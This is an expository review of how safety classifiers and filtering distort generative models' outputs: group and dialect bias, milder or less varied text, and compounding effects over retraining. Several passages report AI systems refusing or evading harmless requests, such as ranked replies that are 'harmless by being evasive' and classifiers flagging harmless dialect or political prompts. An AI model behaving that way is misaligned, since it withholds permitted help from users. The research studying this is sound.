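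The filters used only the images, so OpenAI could test this on the whole dataset by counting words in the captions before and after filtering. "Woman" became 14% less frequent and "man" 6% less frequent. The ratio of "woman" to "man" therefore fell by about 9%, which seems too little to explain the near absence of women among the generated executives. A modest average change in the data can evidently accompany a drastic change for a particular prompt, though OpenAI published no counts for "a ceo".

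The company then tried to restore the original proportions without bringing back the removed images. It gives the example of a dataset with equal numbers of cat and dog images, from which a filter removes half of the cats and three quarters of the dogs. Two thirds of the remaining images show cats. Counting each dog image twice during training restores the balance.

OpenAI reweighted the images that remained after filtering, using a method that doesn't require anyone to name the affected groups in advance. It trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset. Each remaining image's weight was the probability that it came from the unfiltered dataset divided by the probability that it came from the filtered one. If the classifier judged an image 80% likely to come from the unfiltered data, its weight was 0.8/0.2, or 4.

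This classifier had to be deliberately weak. A perfect one would have learned exactly which images the filters removed. It would then have given all the remaining images the same weight, because filtering doesn't change their relative frequencies, and the correction would have had no effect. A weaker classifier detects broad types of image that have become rarer and gives more weight to the remaining examples of those types.

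After further training with these weights, the filtered model behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the prompts that had revealed the problem. Of the words "man" and "woman", one was now 1% less frequent than without filtering and the other 1% more frequent, though OpenAI's text is inconsistent about which is which. Most of the other words OpenAI checked also moved back towards their original frequencies. Reweighting can't recover a kind of image that the filters removed completely, because no examples remain to weight.

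Filtering the training data removed women from one context, and the generator then drew fewer of them in another, pictures for the prompt "a ceo". An output filter would probably not have had this effect, because few pictures drawn for that prompt are sexual or violent and the filter would have accepted nearly all of them. But for prompts whose pictures come close to the threshold, the same classifiers would probably reject more pictures of women than of men.

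### Do current classifiers still make these mistakes?

At least some recent large models have largely lost the old reaction to identity words. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) asked four large language models to classify 3,728 short sentences from HateCheck, a public set of hate speech tests. The set includes 421 templates that appear in identical form for seven groups, including women, Muslims, gay people and disabled people. The models did not filter any outputs in this study.

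One of them, GLM-5.3-Flash, looked less biased when the groups were compared on identical templates. It flagged 10.4% of all the harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group, but on the identical templates the excess for Black people was only 3.6 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 0.2 to 7.8. Eight of the model's 13 false positives for this group were reclaimed slurs, which the test set contains only for some groups. Another model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, wrongly flagged 27 of 173 sentences that quoted hate speech to oppose it, at similar rates whichever group the quotation was about.

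These models no longer treat the name of a group as a sign of hatred, but some still make mistakes when harmless text contains hateful wording. The test is easy, with only 96 harmless templates in the matched part, and the models may have seen HateCheck in training, since it has been public since 2021. The clearest remaining differences between groups were in the hateful text the models missed, rather than the harmless text they wrongly flagged. Two of the models missed hateful sentences about women more often than the same sentences about other groups.

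Dialect still causes large differences in some smaller classifiers. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, tested filters that check prompts for image generators. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite 2,400 harmless prompts and 2,216 harmful ones in five varieties of English. The table gives the percentage of harmless prompts that each filter flagged, calculated from the paper's baselines and differences. The last row shows how many harmful prompts each filter caught in standard American English.

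| | NSFW-T | LatentGuard | OpenAI Moderation API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 15.6 | 3.8 | 0.2 |
| African American English | 32.4 | 8.1 | 0.1 |
| Chicano English | 43.8 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| Colloquial Singaporean English | 21.3 | 8.6 | 0.3 |
| Indian English | 15.7 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| Jamaican English | 8.0 | 6.5 | 0.2 |
| Harmful prompts caught (standard) | 71.6 | 37.3 | 30.0 |

NSFW-T, a small open classifier from 2022, scored a description of a boy on a skateboard at 0.05 in standard English and 0.92 in African American English. Unfamiliar spelling did not cause the difference. Kim, Choi and Kim added enough random typing errors to the standard English version to make it differ from the original as much as the dialect version did, by a numerical measure of similarity, and it scored 0.04. Across all the harmless prompts, such errors changed NSFW-T's false positive rate by less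 than half a percentage point.

Harmless prompts in dialect weren't always flagged more often than those in standard English. NSFW-T flagged fewer in Jamaican English and almost the same number in Indian English. A filter of this kind would therefore make some dialects rarer in the output and leave others as common or even more common, rather than simply making the output more standard.

The researchers also trained a classifier of the same type. When its training data contained only standard English, its false positive rates for the dialects differed from its rate for standard English by an average of 11.5 percentage points. When 1% of the training examples were in dialect, the gap was about 0.1 points. This supports the view that missing dialect examples cause the problem, but the experiment probably makes the fix look easier than it would be in practice, because the same language model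 wrote the training and test prompts and no native speakers checked them.

OpenAI's Moderation API had almost no false positives in any dialect, but it caught only 30% of the harmful prompts in standard English and slightly fewer in most of the dialects. Its low false positive rate is therefore weak evidence of how many harmless prompts it would flag at a threshold strict enough to catch almost all harmful ones.

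Evidence on real web text is harder to interpret. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran three open safety classifiers on sentences that mention people's gender or origin. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 38.1% of the sentences mentioning transgender people and 21.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard flagged 68.3% and 43.6%, respectively. All three classifiers flagged mentions of women more often than mentions of men.

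These rates measure how often the classifiers flagged text, not how often they were wrong. The comparison includes only sentences that at least one of four training-data filters had already flagged. One of those filters was a list of sexual vocabulary, so much of the text may have been pornographic or abusive. In the most extreme result, Llama Guard 3 flagged 95.9% of the mentions of Central Americans, but the sexual word list flagged 99.3% of those sentences, so their subject matter may explain most of that result.

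Two students read a separate sample of 500 sentences and would have kept 91.3% of the text that the safety classifiers flagged. That suggests many false positives, but Stranisci and colleagues had chosen many of the sentences because the systems disagreed on them. They also asked the students whether to remove each text from training data, not whether a chatbot should say it.

Some disputed rejections depend on how the banned category is defined. *GLiGuard* (2026), which presents a small safety classifier, concludes from a review of the classifier's errors that a notable portion of its apparent false positives were prompts that the benchmark had wrongly labelled safe. Developers have an interest in reading their errors this way, but benchmarks do contain wrong labels, which can raise or lower a measured false-positive rate.

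Whether political content counts as harmless can depend on whose definition is used. *TWGuard* (2026) tested Qwen3Guard on prompts in Taiwanese Mandarin. In its strict setting, Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged 3.9% of the harmless prompts, and 18 of its 21 false positives involved political subjects. One prompt asked for a neutral analysis, in the voice of Taiwan's president, of the war in Ukraine and its implications for relations with China. The researchers counted this as ordinary civic discussion, but Qwen3Guard has a category for politically sensitive topics, so it may have been applying its developer's policy correctly. A classifier adapted to Taiwan wrongly flagged 0.2% of the harmless prompts in the same test.

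## Does filtering make the remaining text bland or evasive?

People who worry that safety filters leave only bland text may mean different things. Some may mean that the text is less varied, so repeated requests get much the same answer, and others that its tone is milder, with less conflict and emotion. A related complaint is that answers become evasive and avoid the subject the user raised. These changes can occur separately. For example, ten furious rants may be nearly identical, so they lack variety without being mild.

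To test any of the three claims, researchers need to run one generator on the same prompts with and without the filter, but what they should measure depends on the claim.

- **Variety:** draw many outputs for each prompt and measure how much they differ from one another.
- **Tone:** compare only the harmless outputs, because a filter against injuries is supposed to make stories less violent.
- **Evasiveness:** have someone read each prompt with its reply and judge whether the reply does what the user asked. The prompts should be harmless, since designers want the system to avoid explaining how to make a weapon.

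No published study seems to make these comparisons for rejection sampling with a safety classifier. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) says that making AI safe without making it widely homogenizing "remains understudied". The available evidence comes from calculation and from related methods, mainly best-of-K, training-data filtering and the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant.

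### Why a filter might favour mild or evasive text

A filter makes the output milder overall if the classifier rejects intense but harmless text more often than calm text. Quarrels and threats would then become rarer, like the harmless battle scenes in the earlier example, although the filter wouldn't make any individual text milder.

Specific detail may have a similar disadvantage. "The blade slid past his ribs and tore his sleeve" is harmless, but it contains more words that often appear near injuries than "they fought for a while" does. Vague wording can also hide real harm, as it did when Redwood's classifier accepted the sentence that followed a gunshot. A classifier that accepts vague sentences whether or not they hide harm would make the filtered text vaguer. This is plausible for an injury filter, but nobody seems to have measured it.

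Evasive replies pass almost any safety filter, so they become more common wherever the filter rejects many other replies. Suppose 5% of the generator's replies to a prompt are evasive and the filter accepts all of them. If it accepts 90% of replies overall, about 6% of the accepted replies are evasive, and if it accepts only 10%, half are. The filter could therefore make a system evasive on a few sensitive subjects while changing almost nothing elsewhere.

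### Anthropic's experiment with 16 candidate replies

The most direct observation of evasiveness comes from *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), which included a test of best-of-K. In the study, 324 American crowdworkers chatted with Anthropic's models and tried to make them say something harmful. In one version of the system, the generator wrote 16 candidate replies at each turn, a second model ranked them, and the crowdworker saw the two ranked least harmful. The researchers called this rejection sampling, but it had no threshold and always returned something.

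The researchers tested generators with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters and collected between 1,263 and 1,445 attacks on the ranked version of each. After every conversation, the crowdworker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. By these ratings, the ranked systems were the hardest to attack at every size. The same generators without ranking were about as easy to attack as plain language models, so the ranking probably caused the difference. Automatic harmlessness scores were also better for the ranked systems, but this evidence is weaker because the scores came from the same kind of model that had chosen the replies.

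Ganguli and colleagues thought the ranked systems did well because they tended to be "harmless by being evasive". This was a qualitative impression, and they did not report how often the systems were evasive. In one published conversation, the system first answered a harmful question, then began to demur as the requests got worse.

Choosing from 16 candidates can make a rare type of reply much more common. If 5% of the generator's replies were evasive and always ranked as safest, they would make up about 37% of the replies shown. A threshold filter that accepted half of all replies, including every evasive one, would raise their share to only 10%. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to how evasive a system with a threshold would be.

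This result is also weak evidence about ordinary users. All the crowdworkers were trying to get harmful answers, so some evasion was the right response. But the researchers had trained the ranking model to predict helpfulness as well as harmlessness, because a model can be harmless by refusing to help. The ranking model apparently still ranked the evasive replies highest. A classifier that scores only safety might favour such replies more, since it doesn't reward helpfulness.

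Xu and colleagues saw changes of subject when GPT-2 continued tweets. This is some evidence that filtering makes text evasive, and it comes from prompts that were not deliberate attacks. But changing the subject of a tweet is not quite the same as dodging a question.

### A yes-or-no filter can increase variety

A filter with a fixed threshold does not change the relative odds of any two texts it accepts, so it cannot favour the most typical of them. It can even spread probability more evenly across the outputs. Entropy measures this spread as the average of −ln p over the outputs, where p is the probability of each output.

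Suppose a generator writes one text half of the time and each of fifty others 1% of the time. Its entropy is

0.5 × ln 2 + 50 × 0.01 × ln 100 = 2.65 nats.

If the filter rejects the common text and accepts the fifty others, each appears 2% of the time. The entropy rises to ln 50, or 3.91 nats. A user who got the same text half the time now rarely sees a repeat.

The opposite can happen just as easily. If the filter accepts the common text and rejects the fifty others, the entropy falls from 2.65 to zero, and every user gets the same text. In general, the original entropy equals

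Z × H(accepted) + (1 − Z) × H(rejected) − Z ln Z − (1 − Z) ln(1 − Z),

where H is the entropy within each group. When the acceptance rate Z is one half, filtering increases the entropy only if H(accepted) exceeds H(rejected) by more than 1.39 nats. For equally likely texts, this means that the accepted group must contain more than four times as many texts as the rejected one. A filter that mostly rejects a few stock phrases could meet this condition. One that rejects a large and varied class of harmless text would not.

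Entropy also doesn't measure how much texts differ from one another. If all texts are equally likely and a filter rejects 30% of them, the entropy falls by 0.36 nats no matter which ones it rejects. A reader would hardly notice the loss of a random 30%, but would notice if every fight scene were missing.

The few experiments on how selection affects variety use classifiers other than safety classifiers. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) used a second model to reject bad tokens while a small generator completed sequences of brackets. Of ten completions per prompt, an average of 5.52 were different, compared with 5.84 from ordinary sampling and 5.47 from a more cautious form of it. These differences are within the noise. The experiment also can't test for changes in tone or subject, because bracket sequences have neither.

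*Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025) tested best-of-2 with a model that scores the quality of replies. The ratio of different words to total words rose slightly, from 0.100 to 0.103 with one generator setup and from 0.103 to 0.106 with another. This ratio measures vocabulary across replies to many different prompts, so it could stay the same even if everyone who asked a particular question began to get the same answer.

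*Language GANs Falling Short* (2018) used a classifier to score how realistic each generated text looked and rejected texts below a threshold. According to the paper, a stricter threshold should improve quality, with the usual tradeoff of less diversity. This makes sense for a realism classifier, because unusual texts tend to look less real. A safety classifier would have the same effect only if it treated unusual text as dangerous.

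### Sameness in models without an output filter

Current language models give similar answers to open-ended requests. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave each model 100 such requests, 50 times each, and measured how close the answers were in meaning, on a scale where unrelated answers score between 0.1 and 0.2. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82.

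These numbers overstate the problem. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, pointed out that any two answers to the same request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary. They compared pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief", and found that between 20% and 32% of these pairs also scored above 0.8 for similarity. Pairs in the original study exceeded that level two to three times as often, so these shared features explain only part of the similarity.

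Neither study measured how similar people's answers to the same requests would be. Human writers might also repeatedly compare time to a river, since the metaphor is old and common. *Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, which found that leading models vary much less than human writers.

The repetition is visible in the texts themselves. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 recent models for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the 750 answers included a river. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) examines 20,000 stories that four current models wrote from five prompts. Of these stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, which included the names Elias and Elara and words for lighthouses and clockmakers. *Echoes in AI* (2025) describes similar repetition in the plots of 100 continuations GPT-4 wrote for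 a Kafka short story.

Output filters are unlikely to make a model's replies uniform. If a generator used a river metaphor 40% of the time, a filter could raise that share to 80% only by rejecting five sixths of its other metaphors, nearly all of which are harmless. Commercial filters reject far less than that. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ flagged 0.05% of traffic, which is too little to make the average reply noticeably more uniform.

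Researchers find the same uniformity in open models run without any output filter. They can also compare versions of a model from successive stages of training. A "base" model has only learned to predict text. Developers then usually fine-tune it on example answers, train it to favour answers that people or other models prefer, and finally use reinforcement learning, which rewards good results.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared several versions of Olmo 3, an open model with published training data. They measured variety as the average difference in meaning between 16 answers to the same prompt, across 15 kinds of task. One version learned from reasoning examples written by just two other models and lost 62% of the base model's variety during fine-tuning. Another, which started from that fine-tuned model but learned from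 a broader set of examples, was 38% below the base model after fine-tuning and lost a further 23 percentage points in preference training. Versions made by applying only reinforcement learning to the base model kept 93% of its variety on average.

For creative writing, the effective number of different stories among 16 fell from 6.9 in the base model to about 2.6 in the two assistant versions. A language model judge preferred the assistants' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. Some of the loss of variety may therefore come from removing bad stories, but that wouldn't explain why the remaining ones are so alike.

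The importance of preference training is less clear than many accounts suggest. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) found that answers were already very similar after fine-tuning, before any preference training. They could also produce the effect in base models by opening the text with "Sure! Happy to help." After that phrase, the base version of Llama 3.1 compared time to a river in 87% of its metaphors. When the researchers instead fine-tuned this model on one example that compared time to a sandwich, it didn't start using that comparison. It did so only after they included five to seven copies of the example. They concluded that fine-tuning mostly reveals habits that models acquire when they first learn to predict text.

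That explanation fits rivers better than lighthouses. Hamilton and Mimno found that Elias and his colleagues are uncommon in published literature and in first-stage training data, but appear in preference data that all four models had probably used. These lighthouse stories are also a minority in the later training data, where many other stories contain adult content or copyrighted characters. A preference for safe stories could have helped make lighthouse stories common in the models' output, but the study doesn't establish that. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes another cause. It argues that training a model to maximise its expected reward naturally concentrates its output on a few answers even when many are equally good. The 93% that Olmo 3 kept suggests this effect is sometimes small, although the rewards in that training were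 not human preferences.

Safety training might contribute at any of these stages. Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, argues that improving safety can reduce creative diversity, but relies on other people's studies. To test this claim, a developer would have to train two copies of a model, one with the safety examples and one without, and compare their answers to harmless requests. None of the studies of Olmo and Llama made this comparison.

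### Milder fiction after training

The best evidence of a milder tone also comes from research on training. Li and colleagues cut off 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker* at four different points and had successive versions of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model continue them. They used a classifier to assign an emotion to each sentence and compared the results with the original endings. The table gives the approximate percentage of sentences in three groups.

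| | Human authors | Base model | After all training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 20 | 47 | 7.5 |
| Surprise or curiosity | 21 | 33 | 13 |
| Neutral | 29 | 13 | 45 |

The base model wrote much more conflict than the human authors did, and the finished model wrote much less. Fine-tuning changed sadness and warmth comparatively little, so it did not mute all emotions equally. The continuations also became more uniform in style. Stylistic variation between stories fell from about six times the human authors' level to about half of it.

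Other models also became milder, but less so than OLMo. Conflict, surprise and curiosity together made up about 41% of sentences in the human endings. In the finished versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3, they made up 39%, 35% and 33%, down from between 55% and 68% in the base versions. Training brought these three models closer to the human level, while the finished OLMo model fell far below it, at about 20%.

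An output filter would have to be very strict to change tone as much as OLMo's training did. Suppose it judged single sentences and accepted 70% of them on every prompt, roughly the rate at which Redwood's injury filter accepted random completions. Even if every sentence it rejected showed conflict, it could only lower the share of such sentences from 47% to 24%. Li and colleagues could not say which part of the training caused the change. They mention example answers written in practical prose and raters who prefer conventional stories as possible causes, neither of which has much to do with safety.

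### What happens when developers filter the training data

Filtering the training data has small measured effects on average variety and quality, although it might be expected to reduce variety more than output filtering does, because the generator is never trained on the removed material. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) compared ways to train a language model to avoid toxic text. Filtering the training data somewhat reduced the entropy of the words across 2,048 samples, but did not cause it to collapse.

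A larger experiment with images found no clear loss of quality from filtering. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, trained the same image generator on collections of pictures that differed in size and in the share that was unsafe. From a collection of 7.94 million, they removed the 96,000 pictures flagged by a safety classifier. A standard measure of the distance between generated and real pictures (lower is better) was 28.1 with filtering and 27.9 without. Scores for how well the pictures matched their captions, and for how much people would probably like them, also barely changed.

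In one of their models, another measure of distance roughly doubled, to 71.1, which the researchers interpreted as a loss of variety. That model had learned from only 100,000 pictures, which still included the original 1.2% of unsafe ones, so filtering did not cause the increase. The model trained on the large filtered collection scored 33.1 on the same measure, slightly better than the 36.4 of its unfiltered counterpart.

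The filter in the main comparison removed only 1.2% of the pictures, so the result may not hold for a stricter filter. Averages over thousands of captions can also hide a change that affects only a few prompts, such as the one OpenAI found with "a ceo".

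## Do small changes add up over long texts and repeated training?

A filter that accepts 90% of sentences has a larger effect on a whole story than on a single sentence. If each sentence has a 90% chance of acceptance regardless of what came before, only 0.9^20, or 12%, of unfiltered 20-sentence stories would pass unchanged. The KL divergence grows from 0.105 nats for one sentence to 2.1 for the whole story.

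More stories pass unchanged if the rejections are concentrated in some of them. Suppose half of all stories contain nothing that the filter would reject, while each sentence in the other half has an 80% chance of acceptance. The average acceptance rate is still 90%, but 51% of stories pass unchanged. An altered story may also read much like the original, since the filter may have replaced a sentence with a similar one. How much the story changes depends largely on how each sentence affects the ones after it.

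### One sentence leads to the next

Suppose a generator follows a tense sentence with another tense one 60% of the time, and a calm sentence with a tense one 20% of the time. In the long run, a third of its sentences are tense. A filter that rejects half of the tense sentences and none of the calm ones lowers the two rates to 43% and 11%. If the system adds one sentence to unfiltered text, the new sentence is tense 22% of the time. In a long story, where every sentence follows others that have passed the filter, the share falls to 16%, so a test that adds only one sentence would miss part of the change. The share levels off there because a tense sentence can still follow a calm one.

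Redwood Research tested its injury filter on single sentences, never on long stories. In AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, a 2022 podcast interview, the host suggested letting the system write sentence after sentence, and guessed that peaceful text would lead to more peaceful text. Ziegler expected the same and said that it "probably will get kind of boring at some point". He added that judging quality only one sentence ahead might be "easy mode" compared with generating a whole story. Ziegler knew the system well, but he had no measurements to support his prediction.

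### Rejecting whole stories or single sentences

A system can wait for the whole story and reject it if any sentence contains an injury. Alternatively, it can check each sentence as it comes and redraw only that sentence. Suppose 30% of stories open with a fight. The opening is harmless, but only one in five of these stories stays harmless to the end. The other 70% of stories always do. With a perfect classifier, the two methods give these results:

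| | Unfiltered | Whole-story filtering | Sentence-by-sentence filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens with a fight, injury later | 24% | 0% | 0% |
| Opens with a fight, no injury | 6% | 8% | 30% |
| Other opening | 70% | 92% | 70% |

Whole-story filtering mostly changes which stories people read, cutting the share that open with a fight from 30% to 8%. Sentence-by-sentence filtering leaves that share at 30%, because it has already accepted the opening by the time an injury comes up. It instead changes what happens next, so that all the stories that open with a fight avoid injury, when only a fifth did before. Sentence-by-sentence filtering departs further from the generator, with a KL divergence of 0.48 compared with 0.27, but someone who asked for an adventure story might still prefer it.

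Filtering a story piece by piece can also get stuck. If nearly every continuation of the accepted text contains an injury, the system runs out of attempts, as Redwood's did after a passage about the narrator's searing pain. Whole-story filtering would have started again with a different opening.

Sentence-by-sentence filtering and whole-story filtering give the same result if the acceptance rate at each step never depends on the earlier text. Otherwise, the difference follows from a formula in *AdapTrack* (2025). Sentence-by-sentence filtering divides a text's original probability by the product of the acceptance rates at all its steps, whereas whole-story filtering divides the probabilities of all accepted texts by one number. The product is 0.2 for a harmless story that opens with a fight and 1 for the others, so the odds of the fight story are five times as high under sentence-by-sentence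 filtering.

### Lessons from constrained decoding

Most research on this distortion concerns constrained decoding, which blocks tokens as in the malaria example, usually to make a model follow formal rules such as the grammar of a programming language. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. A model writes five binary digits at random, and the rules allow only 00000 and strings that begin with 1. There are 17 valid strings, so each should have a probability of 1/17. But the model starts with 0 half of the time, and token blocking then allows only zeros, so 00000 has a probability of 1/2.

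The exact correction multiplies each token's probability by the chance that the unfiltered generator would go on to finish a valid text. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* calls this chance the "expected future grammaticality". In the story example, it is 0.2 for a fight opening and 1 for any other. Applying it reduces the share of fight openings to 8%, the same as filtering whole stories.

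Computing this chance exactly would require summing over all possible continuations, so researchers estimate it. Özgü and colleagues trained small predictors on 1,000 ordinary outputs for each of 14 grammars for short logical formulas. With the open model Mistral-7B, the KL divergence of token blocking from the correct distribution ranged from 0.006 to 0.52 and averaged 0.16, so the distortion can vary a great deal even between similar tasks. One of the simplest predictors reduced the average to 0.04.

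The distortion from token blocking can also slightly reduce accuracy. In *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write calls to other software. They ran 16 candidates in parallel and repeatedly reweighted them to reduce the distortion. The calls were correct 69.7% of the time when the candidates came from token blocking, and 71.6% when a second model also estimated which tokens were likely to lead to a valid ending. The second method took about ten times as long as unconstrained generation.

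These outputs are short, and a parser can usually tell whether a fragment can still become valid. A safety classifier has to guess. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, propose a filter that predicts, for each possible next token, the chance that the finished text will be unsafe. It blocks the token if this chance exceeds a threshold t. Let u be the share of unfiltered outputs for a prompt that are unsafe. If the predictions are exact, the share of safe texts that the filter alters is at most

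(1 − t)/t × u/(1 − u).

This formula does not depend on the length of the text. When a text first crosses the threshold, its chance of ending badly is greater than t. For every safe text that the filter alters, it therefore also alters at least t/(1 − t) unsafe ones, and only a limited number of texts are unsafe.

In the story example, u is 0.24. With a threshold of 0.75, the filter blocks every fight opening, because 80% of them lead to an injury. This alters 7.9% of the harmless stories, which is below the formula's limit of 10.5%.

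The formula gives protection only if the threshold is higher than u. The injury filter's threshold was far below its base rate, so even with exact predictions the filter could have altered every harmless text and stayed within the formula's limit. Inexact predictions can break the guarantee at any threshold. Einbinder and colleagues therefore suggest choosing the threshold by testing it on a separate set of safe texts.

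The method in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* gives the same distribution as whole-text filtering because it rules out only openings that cannot lead to a valid text. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (Kim, Berg-KirkPatrick and D'Antoni, 2026) also lets filters reject valid outputs that the model would very rarely write. One filter for the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B rejects any program that begins with blank space, because the model's programs that start this way almost never work.

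The same rule would be risky in a safety filter. A harmless dialect that appears in one output in a thousand might count as rare enough to lose. The developers might not notice the dialect, since a random sample of 500 outputs would contain no example of it 61% of the time.

### Training on accepted outputs

A model trained on accepted outputs can inherit the filter's bias. Welbl and colleagues explain this with a thought experiment. They imagine filtering the outputs of a generator that exactly reproduces the distribution of its training data, then training a new model on the accepted outputs (distillation). Since the generator's outputs have the same distribution as the original data, training on the accepted ones is equivalent to filtering the original data and training on what remains. If the new model learns perfectly, it has the same biases as the filtered system.

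Welbl and colleagues note that training is imperfect in practice and can change or amplify biases in the data. These biases may not show up in the new model's loss. They prove that if a filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, it raises the loss on a text of n tokens by at most −ln(ε)/n per token. This limit shrinks as texts get longer, which makes the filter's effect harder to detect from the loss. Even if the filter accepted texts about female actors only one time in a hundred million, the loss on a 1,000-token text about them would rise by at most about 0.018 nats per token.

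Suppose the developer now filters the new model's outputs with the same yes-or-no filter and trains another model on them. If learning is perfect, the output distribution does not change again, because the new model already writes only texts that the filter accepts (its acceptance rate is 1).

A filter that accepts texts probabilistically keeps changing the output with each round of training. If it accepts texts with a certain feature at 0.8 times the rate of other texts, each round multiplies the feature's odds by 0.8. After five rounds, the odds are 0.8^5, or about a third, of their original value. A dialect that began at 10% of the output would fall to 3.5%.

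Repeated best-of-K selection compounds too. Choosing the safest of four texts, each of which was already the safest of four, is the same as choosing the safest of 16, so five rounds of best-of-4 are equivalent to one round of best-of-1,024.

The effect of even a yes-or-no filter can compound if the next model learns imperfectly from the filtered texts. The filter in the battle-scene example rejected 12 of the 17 harmless battle scenes, which cut their share of the output to 6.25%. If the next model writes battle scenes at this lower rate but still produces all 17 in equal proportions, the filter again rejects 12 of the 17, and the share falls to about 2%. A model that generalises from its examples may well behave like this to some degree, since the rejected texts are missing from its training data and nothing there marks them as rejected.

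### How much current training pipelines reject

*THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports rejection rates for a method in which models generate their own safety training data. The study used seven open models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Each model answered every prompt once, and Llama Guard 3 discarded the responses it classified as unsafe. The table gives the percentage it discarded.

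| Model | Harmless prompts | Harmful prompts, with an instruction to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.07 | 4.84 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.93 | 3.29 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.74 | 0.16 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 11.01 | 12.86 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 2.69 | 2.93 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 0.81 | 0.48 |

For the Qwen3 models, the filter discarded about 1% of the responses to harmless prompts, so it could not have changed any feature's frequency in that data by more than about one percentage point. It could still have removed every response on a rare subject. For R1-Distill-1.5B, it discarded 11%, so frequencies could have changed much more. These rates don't distinguish false positives from responses that were unsafe.

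Imperfect retraining may change the model's output more than a filter this mild does. Lee and colleagues prove that, on a harmless prompt, the total variation distance between the original and retrained models is at most the rejection rate plus √(δ/2), where δ is the KL divergence between the filtered distribution and the one the retrained model learned. A δ of only 0.02 nats adds ten percentage points to this upper bound.

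The low rates for harmful prompts come partly from the added instruction, which told the model that the prompt was harmful and that it should refuse. When Qwen3-0.6B answered HarmBench, a separate set of harmful requests, without this instruction, Llama Guard 3 judged 68% of its responses harmful. Like the instruction to write "amazing", the added instruction may also have changed the relative odds of the accepted responses.

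After training, six of the seven models refused slightly more harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The largest increase was from 0.8% to 2.8%. Accuracy on mathematics and science questions mostly stayed about the same or improved. Those tests would not detect a change in subject matter, dialect or variety.

Lee and colleagues also tried a stricter rule from earlier work, without the instruction to refuse. They drew five responses to each prompt and kept the prompt only if all five passed. A prompt whose responses pass 95% of the time has a 77% chance of being kept, while one whose responses pass 50% of the time has a 3% chance. The rule therefore mostly keeps prompts that the model already handles safely. Training on the remaining prompts did not make Qwen3-8B safer, and its average rate of harmful responses and unnecessary refusals went from 19.6% to 21.3%.

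### Many rounds of selection

Lee and colleagues ran only one round and left repeated training to future work. The closest evidence comes from research on model collapse, the deterioration that can occur when models learn from earlier models' outputs. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), common patterns become overrepresented, rare ones fade, and biases in selection tend to grow from round to round. The damage can appear after only a few rounds.

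Repeated training on a model's own outputs can remove rare features even without a filter. A feature that appears in one output in 10,000 will be missing from a random sample of 10,000 outputs 37% of the time, and a model trained only on that sample may never produce it again. To find out how much a safety filter adds to this loss, researchers would have to run the same training loop with and without it.

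In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) analyse training loops in which each model learns from outputs selected by score. In each round, many candidates are drawn and one is picked, favouring higher scores, and the next model learns the resulting distribution exactly. Each round then multiplies an output's probability by e^r, where r is its score, and rescales all probabilities to sum to 1. If one harmless text scores 0.1 higher than another, its relative odds rise by about 11% per round and become 148 times as high after 50 rounds. Falahati and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Ferbach and colleagues that a single fixed score eventually concentrates all the probability on the highest-scoring outputs.

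A more hopeful result is that if the selection step switches at random between two scores that favour different outputs, both favoured groups can survive indefinitely. This preserves only limited variety, because the probability of all other outputs shrinks towards zero. For example, a dialect that neither score favours would still disappear.

Selection can sometimes help. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) cites research in which repeated training amplified biases, but also a study in which selecting outputs with a verifier, a model that checks them, prevented collapse. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) cites several studies in which adding enough human-written text prevented or reduced collapse.

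The dialect in the earlier example makes up 10% of human text, and the filter accepts it at 0.8 times the usual rate. If each round's training data is half human text and half accepted outputs, the dialect's share settles at about 8.4% instead of falling towards zero. If the developer also filters the human text, the share settles at about 6.9%.

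## Why can a pairwise preference test miss the change?

Redwood Research's injury filter rejected about a quarter of the harmless completions, yet people who compared filtered and unfiltered sentences liked them almost equally. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that filtering had a negligible effect on quality. Both results can be true because the raters judged which of two sentences continued a story better, and a filter can remove a whole subject without making any single sentence worse.

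### How raters compared the sentences

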